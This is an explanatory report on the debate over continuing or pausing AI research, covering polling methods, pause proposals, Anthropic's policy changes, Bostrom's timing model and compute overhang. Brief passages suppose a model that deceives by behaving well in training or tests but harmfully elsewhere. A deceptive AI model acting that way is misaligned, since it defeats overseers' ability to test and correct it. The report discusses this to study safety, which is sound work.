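# Public attitudes to continuing or pausing AI research to avoid harm

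## What research, a pause and public support mean in this debate

Artificial intelligence (AI) research includes both making computer systems more capable and studying how they behave and what could go wrong with them. Since at least 2023, scientists, companies and campaign groups have argued publicly about whether avoiding harm from AI calls for more of this research or a halt to part of it. Pollsters have asked the public versions of this question.

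Both sides admit that nobody, including the engineers, fully understands how the most capable AI systems work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that the forces driving AI forward are too strong for anyone to stop. Researchers must therefore hurry to learn how the systems work inside before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, makes the same admission in *The Problem* but wants governments to halt development, because it expects human extinction if companies build smarter-than-human AI with anything like today's methods.

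The admission still applies to the newest systems. On 4 September 2026, the day after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that AI makers cannot fully control their products because they do not fully understand them.

The first conclusion can be called the safety-requires-research argument. It holds that harms from AI come largely from not understanding it, so research must continue if people are to avoid them. MIRI does not object to understanding AI. Its researchers think there are ways in principle to build AI without today's defects, though they regard this as a distant hope. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, make their prediction of disaster conditional on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI", in a passage that Lawfare quotes. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether understanding can catch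 up while companies keep training stronger models, or whether the training must wait. The two sides also differ on how much understanding would help. MIRI doubts that even good tools for looking inside a superintelligent system would make it safe, because the machinery that made it work would also make it dangerous.

### In what sense nobody understands AI

A programmer who writes ordinary software can point to the line of code behind anything it does. In Amodei's example, a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed that option. Developers build chatbots and similar systems differently, using deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains roughly as follows. A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Developers run large amounts of text,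 images or other data through the network and score its output against a training goal, such as predicting the next word. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights. After enough adjustments the network does the task well, but nobody chose the individual weights or wrote down what they stand for.

The developers end up with billions or trillions of numbers. They know the learning procedure and can inspect any of the numbers, but they often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output, because the model spreads each piece of information across many units.

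This ignorance is only partial, because interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, has produced some results. Amodei describes how Anthropic's researchers traced the steps a model took to answer a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model's internal pattern for "Dallas" set off the one for "Texas", which led to "Austin". The company had also found more than 30 million such patterns, each matching a concept, in one medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei guesses that even a small model may hold a billion or more. The Safety Report also cautions that interpretability methods rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them wrongly.

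As a result, developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and they cannot give the numerical guarantees of reliability often required in mature safety-critical industries. Governments therefore face what the Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". They may bring in useless or harmful rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for firm evidence. The dispute over whether to continue or pause AI research is one version of this dilemma.

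Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% of the 912 who answered this question thought it more likely than not.

### Two kinds of research

"AI research" can mean capability research, which aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more, or safety research, which aims to make them safer. A person may well want more of one and less of the other. Grace and colleagues defined safety research for their respondents as AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving what the systems can do. Their examples included making machine-learning algorithms easier for humans to interpret, studying long-term risks to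 human existence, and formal verification (mathematically proving that a program behaves as specified). They also listed policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits, so their category is somewhat wider than laboratory work on understanding AI and reducing its risks.

Researchers agreed much more about safety research than about the speed of AI progress. Of the 1,329 who received the safety research question, 70% thought society should give such research more priority than it then had. The same survey asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, and about 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. The respondents were specialists, only 15% of those invited took part, and their answers are three years old. But the results show that support for "AI research" in a poll could reflect a view about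 safety research or a quite different view about the speed of AI progress.

The definition sorts work by its main aim, so it is hard to apply to work that has two. Interpretability research is a clear example. Amodei wants a kind of brain scan that would show, before a company released a model, whether the model tended to deceive. He also says that Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially to gain an advantage over competitors, particularly in industries that highly value explanations. The law requires mortgage lenders, for instance, to explain their decisions, which keeps them from using opaque models. A method that let them explain a model's decisions would both reduce a risk and open a market. Anyone who proposes to stop capability research but continue safety research has to decide how to treat work like this.

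### What a pause would stop

A pause is a temporary halt to some defined AI work. The word tells a listener little until somebody fills in what stops and for how long. A proposal might stop:

- the training of models above a stated level of size or power, while people go on using and studying the models that already exist;
- the release of new models, while companies go on training them and using them in-house (the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading companies already have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public);
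- all AI research, safety research included.

The best-known proposal is to pause training. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

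The signatories said the halt "does not mean a pause on AI development in general". They wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules for advanced AI, with outside experts auditing compliance. They also wanted research and development to shift towards making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret, and they asked for robust public funding for technical safety research. Someone who agreed with all of this letter, the most famous call for a pause, would therefore support both a pause and more research of this kind.

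About a week later, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) narrowed the request further. The pause would not affect systems already on the market, and it would apply only to the few organisations able to train frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time. The institute suggested setting a threshold for the total computation used in a training run to decide which models counted as "more powerful".

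That measure is now dated. The Safety Report notes that developers get more of their improvements than before from techniques applied after initial training and from extra computing power when a model is used, so a limit on training computation alone may miss some of what makes a new model stronger. A pause today would also need a new reference point, since developers passed GPT-4 long ago.

The length of the pause is unclear. The letter asked for "at least" six months, while the institute's FAQs left out those two words and conceded that the wider programme of oversight would take longer than six months. The letter also said, without giving a date, that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". Readers could take this to mean a six-month break or a stop that lasts until somebody proves the next system safe. MIRI's demand that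 governments halt development sets no fixed period, and later calls for a slowdown have set different limits again. People who tell a pollster that they support "a pause" may therefore mean very different things.

### What a poll can measure

Public support for a pause, or for research, is in practice the share of respondents who picked one answer to one question. Several choices by the pollster affect that share. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the main ones.

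In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, which lets a pollster generalise from a thousand people to a country. Of 112 studies of AI opinion that Dreksler and colleagues looked at, only 18% used one. Another 39% made some effort to match their sample to the population, and 43% recruited people online with no such effort. Pollsters often correct a sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents for more and others for less until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, gender and party. Weighting corrects only for what the pollster has measured. If the people who join online panels like technology more than other people of the same age and party, the weighted figure will still be too favourable to technology.

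The margin of error measures how much a poll result may vary because of random sampling. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents and an even split, this is about 3 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 250, such as one age band, it is about 6 points. For the difference between two separate polls of 1,000 people, it is about 4.4 points, so a rise in support from 52% to 55% could be due to chance. The calculation assumes random selection, which most AI polls lack, and does not cover errors caused by question wording.

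Wording can move answers by far more than 3 points. An agree/disagree question asks whether the respondent accepts a single statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever they hear, a habit called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* argues that this habit makes false beliefs look more common than they are. Pew Research Center (2010) acknowledged that the format is prone to bias but said it keeps some of these questions because changing them would break a series of answers that goes back years.

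A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one of two positions. This removes the temptation to simply say yes, but it also prevents respondents from choosing both. Suppose a pollster asks whether scientists should continue AI research to make AI safe, or pause AI until it is safe. Someone who shares the 2023 letter's view that one kind of work should be paused and another expanded has no answer that fits, and the published result will count that person as supporting only the option they picked.

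A framing effect is a change in survey answers caused by a question's wording rather than its subject. Researchers can detect one by giving different wordings to random halves of the same sample, as Grace and colleagues did in their survey of AI researchers. Half named the year by which machines would have a given chance of outperforming humans at every task, and the other half gave the chance of this happening by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. Since wording changed specialists' answers about their own field by a factor of two, it probably also affects the public's answers about a pause.

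Some respondents have no view to report. They may still produce an answer on the spot, which survey researchers call a pseudo-opinion. In 2022 the polling company Ipsos asked people about a political candidate who did not exist, and, as Dreksler and colleagues recount, 6% claimed to know "a great deal" about the candidate and another 6% "a fair amount". A "don't know" option lets such people step aside, but only 11% of the AI survey questions in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used had one. iMediaEthics, in *What Pew's Defense of Polling Accuracy Tells Us*, objects that leaving the option out creates an illusion of informed opinion, and cites a Pew poll in which 96% of Americans appeared to have an opinion on trans fats. (The article uses "forced choice" for any question without a "don't know" option, which is a different matter from having to choose between two positions.)

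Some AI polls come from advocacy pollsters, organisations that publish polls and also campaign for a policy the polls ask about. Their figures may be sound, but a sponsor with a cause can choose favourable wording or leave an unwelcome result unpublished. In medicine, where researchers have studied this problem longest, industry funding is associated with conclusions that favour industry. Dreksler and colleagues advise reading the question and the full results instead of the headline, whoever the sponsor is. They give a British example from the Office for National Statistics, in which 28% of adults said that AI has more risks than benefits and 14% said the reverse. A headline writer could report that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one and leave out the largest group, the 43% who said that the risks and benefits were equal.

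## The argument that avoiding harm requires more AI research

The safety-requires-research argument has four premises:

1. Harm from AI comes largely from people not understanding AI systems.
2. People learn to understand AI systems by studying them directly.
3. The systems that matter most for safety are the most capable ones.
4. A pause would stop or weaken the study of those systems.

Anyone who accepts all four has a reason to oppose a pause. Some people also conclude that companies must keep making AI more capable, but none of the four includes that claim.

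### Ignorance as the source of harm

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives two reasons to expect danger from AI. The first is that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic compares the difficulty to that of a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The second reason is that rapid progress could disrupt jobs, economies and the balance of power between countries, and competition could push companies or governments to deploy untrustworthy systems.

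Ignorance explains the technical danger well but much less of the social one, because a company can understand its product perfectly and still put a whole profession out of work with it. Anthropic similarly concedes that if AI turns out to be easy to make safe, the main remaining risks will be ones like deliberate misuse, widespread automation and shifts in international power. It also expects the two dangers to compound, since people living through an upheaval will find it harder to build AI carefully. That is at least as good a reason to slow down as to do more research.

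Nora Belrose also opposes a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay for an online debate, but she relies much less on people's ignorance of how AI works. She calls AI models "white boxes" because developers can read and change every number inside them, which nobody can do with a brain. Belrose thinks training would almost certainly weaken any secret plan to harm people, since such a plan wouldn't improve the model's scores. Her claim is about control, though, and developers can partly control a system without understanding it. One commenter on the essay doubted that existing interpretability tools could reliably distinguish a model that had learned to behave well everywhere from one that behaved well in training but would harm people elsewhere. If the commenter is right, developers still need to understand what the numbers inside a model do, even though they can change them.

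### Learning from real systems

Anthropic argues that scientists seldom make fast progress without close contact with what they study. In its example from AI, researchers long assumed on theoretical grounds that neural networks might get stuck during training, at settings that no small adjustment would improve. But adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network, surprised them.

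According to Belrose, safety researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on before OpenAI launched GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. She thinks most of this work achieved little, and says that MIRI, then at the forefront of theoretical safety research, has admitted that its own efforts failed. OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that unruly language models could be turned into helpful assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Belrose counts this as a real advance in safety. She expects a pause to bring back a "winter" in which nobody can test plausible but false ideas.

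The comparison is imperfect because safety researchers before 2020 had no capable model to study, whereas a halt on training new models would leave them with every existing model. Belrose feared that researchers would be stuck with GPT-4, the most capable model when she wrote, but a training pause today would leave them with far stronger models. Her history applies better to a pause that banned experiments altogether, or to one that continued after researchers had learned all they could from existing models.

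Experiments can also mislead, as Anthropic admits. In its most pessimistic scenario, nobody can solve AI safety, yet the evidence might look reassuring until very powerful systems exist. A model that passed even very hard tests might be safe, or might only be behaving as if it were. The company hopes to tell the two cases apart with interpretability, though it expects this to be very difficult. It thinks other methods have almost no chance of doing so. More experiments will therefore improve understanding only if researchers can design some that a deceptive model would fail.

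Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, makes a related argument. In an interview that Belrose quotes, he said the only way he knew to solve a problem like this was to iterate, learn early and limit the number of occasions when developers must get something right first time. This favours releasing a series of slightly stronger models, so that developers find each model's faults while they are still minor. However, those faults affect users and bystanders, and the method works only for mistakes that people survive and can correct. Nate Soares of MIRI compares building a safe general AI to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. Belrose answers that developers would have only one chance to succeed mainly if AI improved in a sudden jump. If it improves gradually, they can use well-tested models of one generation to help make the next one safe.

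### Why the most capable models

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it existed in large part because it thought safety researchers needed to work on frontier models. It gave four grounds beyond the general observation that large models behave differently from small ones:

- Many of the most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human level, and researchers may be unable to make headway on them without such systems.
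- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge.
- Researchers need to know how safety methods change as models grow.
- If future large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need convincing evidence of it, and Anthropic expects that only work on large models can provide this.

The company added in a footnote that API access, which lets outside programmers send requests to a model, is not enough, and that researchers have to develop AI systems in-house to do interpretability or retrain a model. *The Checklist*, a plan for what succeeding at AI safety would involve, also treats safety work as largely dependent on access to frontier AI, under the heading "Not Missing the Boat on Capabilities".

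Some of these reasons justify using large models but not training new ones. Researchers can try debate on any large enough model and keep using that model for years. To see how a method changes with scale, they can compare existing models of different sizes. Stronger models are needed only to study problems that have not yet appeared and to gather evidence about future models. The search for such evidence may also lead a company to build a very dangerous model to prove that such models are dangerous.

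Anthropic's researchers wanted to train deception and similar traits into small models that were too weak to do harm, so that they could isolate and study those traits. The company ruled out doing this with models capable of serious harm. It accepted that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called the choice a balancing act. A developer can also study a frontier model without releasing it. After Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022, it prioritized safety research over releasing the model to the public.

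### What a pause would take away

A halt on all AI research would also stop safety research. Under a pause on training alone, like the one proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, researchers could still study existing models but not the ones companies would otherwise have trained.

Anthropic wrote that if the evidence pointed to a nearly hopeless situation, the right course could be to direct collective effort into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. Although it had argued for access to frontier models, the company evidently thought safety research could still be of some use without a steady supply of stronger ones.

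Belrose expects even a limited pause to hinder safety research. She thinks governments would want to check whether a safety project might also make AI more capable, and that the need for approval would slow safety research as, in her view, the US Food and Drug Administration slows medical research. She also predicts that the least careful researchers would join laboratories in countries without a pause, and that others would work illegally. She has no data for these forecasts and says that some are probably wrong. But a pause could obstruct safety research if its drafters did not clearly exempt that research.

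### Compute overhang

Even if safety research continued during a pause, the period afterwards might be more dangerous. One reason is compute overhang, computing power that builds up unused during a pause. Belrose points out that most pause proposals do not cover the development of better chips, which would be hard to stop because the same chips are used in consumer electronics and science. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computing power the same money could buy in graphics chips, the kind used for AI, doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, chips would offer 16 times as much computing power for the money after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after a twenty-year pause. Companies could then use the whole gain at once. *Pause For Thought*, an article on the same debate, describes this as sudden progress replacing gradual progress, which lets people find and fix faults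 in fairly simple systems.

The size of the overhang depends on the length of the pause. At Belrose's rate, six months would improve the chips' value by about 15%, and two years by about 74%. Neither figure includes chips that companies might stockpile during the pause, although a ban on large training runs would also remove one reason to buy them. Belrose argues in the same essay that returns to extra computing power diminish fairly sharply, which is one of her reasons for expecting gradual progress if nobody interferes. Diminishing returns would also make the jump in AI capabilities after a pause smaller than the jump in computing power.

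Governments could also lift a pause in stages. Belrose replies that the hardware legally available for training would still improve faster than without a pause, and she doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule. Overhang is a serious objection to a long pause that doesn't cover hardware and ends abruptly, but a weak objection to a six-month halt.

### Staying at the front

In February 2026 Anthropic gave falling behind as another reason for a careful developer not to stop. The company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, first published in September 2023, had included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes that commitment depend on what its competitors do.

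Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better by acting together but each has reason not to act alone. The overall risk from AI depends on all the leading developers. If one paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on, the company wrote, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones "would lose their ability to do safety research". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost relayed. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but it changed the rule because it thought the situation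 likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic would still delay its work in some circumstances. If it clearly led the field with a highly capable model, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures, it would delay until its own were as good. The company has since revised the policy, and version 3.4, in force from July 2026, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

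The Centre for the Governance of AI says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that its first reaction to the change was "rather negative", though it notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Others dispute how firm those commitments were. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the policy had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. In a discussion of that post, one reader quoted an earlier description of such policies, which said developers would delay if necessary to get safeguards ready in time. The reader thought it would be odd if that had meant delaying only when rivals did the same.

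Anthropic's argument applies only to a company that stops alone, because if every frontier developer stopped at the same time, none would fall behind. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. *Pause For Thought* extends the worry to government-imposed pauses, arguing that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, and that China would catch up if only America paused. Belrose considers a worldwide pause highly unlikely, given the economic and military rewards for cheating. She would oppose one anyway, because she fears that the powers needed to enforce it would lead to permanent tyranny. Someone who thinks the main countries could verify a joint halt, and limit the powers of those enforcing it, can support one while accepting that a careful company should not stop alone.

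Another problem is that each developer can believe it is the responsible one and must not fall behind. If they all believe this, they all continue their research.

### Bostrom's model of when safety work pays off

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also thinks researchers will learn most from the real system, but he concludes a pause may be worthwhile once that system exists. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Disease and old age are already killing people, so a delay would also lead to deaths. Bostrom asks how long it is worth waiting for safety research to reduce the risk.

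His basic model gives people an average of 40 more years of life. It supposes that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years, by holding everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. If people had to choose between launching now and never launching, a launch would raise life expectancy as long as its chance of killing everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If they can wait, the best delay in years is

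*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m₀* + *r*)/(*m₀* − *m₁*)]

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if they launch today, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. Safety work shrinks the risk at rate *r*; if it cuts the risk by a fraction *g* each year, then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

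With a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives these delays:

| Yearly cut in risk from safety research | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 10% | About 8 months |
| 50% | About 2 years 7 months |
| 90% | About 15 months |

If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. A higher starting risk lengthens the delay. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the delay is a little over nine years.

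Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research vary. In Phase 1, before the system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, and they make moderate progress. Phase 2 begins when the system exists but nobody has yet deployed it at scale. Researchers can now examine the system itself, run it under restrictions and use it to help with their work, so he expects a "safety windfall". Progress is very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year. It then returns to roughly its Phase 1 speed for several years and finally becomes very slow, because researchers have solved the easier problems. For many initial levels of risk, the best plan in this model is to pause for between a few months and a few years at the start of Phase 2. Hurrying through Phase 1 to reach the windfall sooner can also be worthwhile.

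Bostrom also models a case in which nobody knows the true risk but researchers can test the system, and riskier systems fail more often. The best launch date then depends on the test results. Developers should launch sooner if the tests go well and keep working if the system keeps failing.

Nobody has measured the windfall, and Bostrom assumes the speed of progress in each phase. The case for hurrying would fail if the finished system were too dangerous to study, or if MIRI is right that understanding such a system would not make it safe. The calculation also counts only people alive now. Bostrom notes that in his earlier work, which included future generations, even very long delays could be best if they lowered the risk of extinction. When he posted the paper on a forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said that other important factors would affect the best timing. Haggstrom,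 in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

A late pause also has to be possible when the time comes. Bostrom thinks it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, much as Anthropic says it would, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, and the windfall may last longer than that. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two sides might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

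He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. Overhang could come from improved algorithms as well as from chips. People would also miss the chance to get used to weaker AI, and a temporary halt might become a permanent ban. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarizes the advice as saying that a pause or slowdown might make sense at the very end, but is risky.

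### From safety research to all AI research

If the four premises hold, people should keep studying the most capable AI systems. "AI research must continue" can mean just that, but it can also mean that companies must keep training stronger systems. The second claim needs the extra premise that safety research cannot make enough progress unless capability research continues.

Belrose defends a version of this premise. She expects critics to object that RLHF and similar advances also made AI more capable, and replies that this proves her point, because "alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable". Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Anthropic says that capability research produces the models its safety researchers study.

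How Anthropic sorts its projects suggests that safety research can be separated from capabilities research. The company classes work that makes models more efficient or better at any task as capabilities. A separate category covers training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, such as RLHF, which Anthropic says often have economic value. A third, "alignment science", studies whether those methods succeed, and includes interpretability and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Belrose's claim fits the training methods well but is less convincing for alignment science, because finding out that a model lies does not in itself make the model more capable. Anthropic also said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress in the field, so it must think it can tell the two kinds of research apart.

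Safety researchers may still sometimes need a stronger model. That would justify some capability research, but not every project, and not necessarily the current speed. To justify continuing without limits, a supporter has to show that researchers learn enough from each new generation of models to make up for the danger it adds. Otherwise, continuing makes people less safe even though researchers keep learning. Neither Anthropic's 2023 statement nor Belrose's essay measures that balance.

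### Developers' interests

The argument suits the companies that make it. Anthropic sells frontier models and says that safety research requires developing them in-house. According to Zvi, many observers now expect the company to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. Anthropic itself wrote in 2023 that its work on AI development might have biased its expectation of rapid progress. In June 2026, it proposed that governments make testing and disclosure compulsory, but wanted to preserve "the conditions for continued innovation" (Anthropic, 2026). Such rules would impose duties on the company while letting it continue to develop AI.

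AI companies' commercial interest in the argument does not show that it is wrong, just as a drug company's profit from a drug does not show that the drug fails. Bostrom, an academic, also argues that researchers will learn most from the real system. Anthropic has also made statements that do not help its commercial case. It acknowledges that careful developers have not yet lost the ability to do safety research, and it says that bad enough evidence would call for a halt.

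Self-interest matters most where outsiders cannot check a claim. Anyone can examine Belrose's hardware figures, or compare what researchers have published about small and large models. Outsiders would find it much harder to judge how far safety research would suffer if a particular company fell six months behind, because the company holds most of the evidence. An independent body would need access to the company's models and records to judge that.

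## The argument for a pause, and the research it would allow

Most people who want a pause agree with their opponents that developers do not understand their systems well enough. They add that companies are making AI more capable faster than anyone is learning how it works. If that is right, each new generation of models widens the gap, and slowing capability research gives researchers time to catch up. This argument does not require anyone to stop studying AI.

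In December 2022, Katja Grace, who also led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, made an early case for slowing AI development. At the time, many people who feared an AI catastrophe hoped to build a safe version of very powerful AI before anyone built a dangerous one. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) suggested that they also try to stop people from building the dangerous one, at least while nobody knew how dangerous it was. She observed that people in technical safety work respond to enormous problems with enthusiasm for enormous efforts. She doubted that slowing AI was much harder than designing an acceptably safe machine that could take over the world and finishing it before anyone finished a dangerous one.

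Grace wanted people to consider a slowdown but did not commit to one plan. She counted several measures as slowing down, including reducing funding for AI in general, moving people and money away from the riskiest projects, and halting some kinds of system until people could be confident they were safe. Safety research could continue under all of these. Later proposals are more specific and differ widely in what they would stop.

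### What the proposals would stop

The Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter, released a Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. In *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from both left and right.

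One signatory wrote in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The ban could end only once both conditions held, and the statement sets no date. The ban would still allow people to develop and study systems below superintelligence, and the institute thinks AI tools could do a great deal of good. However, the statement gives no way to tell which training run would produce superintelligence, so a company could keep training stronger models and claim to respect the ban. Scientists are unlikely to agree on how to build superintelligence safely without much more safety research, so the signatories have a reason to want that research to continue.

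In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for a much broader, worldwide halt that would end some research as well as training. They want it to last far longer than a few months because they do not expect anyone to learn soon how to make superintelligence safe. They would place all large collections of advanced chips under international supervision. They would also make it illegal to publish research into more efficient AI techniques, since these would let people train dangerous systems on fewer chips than inspectors were looking for. People could still work on the theory of AI safety, but Yudkowsky and Soares put more hope in first finding ways to make humans more intelligent.

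Employees of the AI companies have asked for much less. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (full text in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, in case this ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

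The letter would not stop anything by itself, so people with quite different aims could sign it. One OpenAI employee who signed was against stopping, while another, Micah Carroll, wanted governments to have the option of an indefinite ban on AI development. A Google DeepMind employee who goes by Xerxes wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. By a rough count that Zvi quotes, the signatories were about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the letter cannot show what most employees think. The signatories hoped to use extra time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Nate Soares thought the letter was too soft, because he doubted that either would contain machines able to improve themselves.

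Dario Amodei signed the letter and went further six weeks later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In his 2025 essay, he had treated AI progress as unstoppable and told interpretability researchers to hurry, but now he wanted to slow progress as well. He specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his plan, companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would check that they had. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the speed of AI progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

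In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed legislation that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The company could continue all its safety research in that time, and most of its capability research too, as long as its staff used older models.

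The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, replied to the second essay with *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The reply called for a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown. "Research and development" could include safety research, but the group's own plan for limiting computing power would treat safety research separately and expand it.

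### When a pause gains research time

A pause does not necessarily give safety researchers more time, because they may get less done while it lasts, and companies may work faster afterward to make up for the delay. The following calculation illustrates this with numbers invented for this report.

Suppose a pause on training lasts *P* years, and safety research runs at a fraction *f* of its normal rate during that time. Researchers then do *f* × *P* years' worth of work during the pause. When it ends, companies catch up, and this removes *D* years from the time left before dangerous systems arrive. Researchers lose those *D* years of work at their normal rate. The pause gains research time only if

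*f* × *P* > *D*

If a pause lasts two years and catch-up removes half a year, the result depends on *f* as follows:

| Rate of safety research during the pause (*f*) | Work done during the pause, in years (*f* × *P*) | Gain or loss, in years (*f* × *P* − *D*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | +1.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | +2.5 |

Opponents of a pause tend to think *f* is low and *D* is high. Belrose expects regulators to hinder safety research, which would lower *f*, and compute overhang would raise *D*. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, similarly considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later from a worse position.

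Supporters reply that *f* could be close to 1 because researchers could still study existing models during a pause on training, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes. It could be higher if companies moved staff and chips from capability research to safety research.

*D* depends heavily on what companies may still do during the pause. Lifland estimates that if a company delays one large training run by six weeks but continues its other research and development, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. On the two-to-three-day estimate, catch-up would cancel about 39 of the 42 days, and safety research would have to run at around 94% of its normal rate for the delay to help. It probably would, since nobody has stopped safety research, but the gain would be a few days at most.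 A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. In the group's modelling, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are middle values from very wide ranges.

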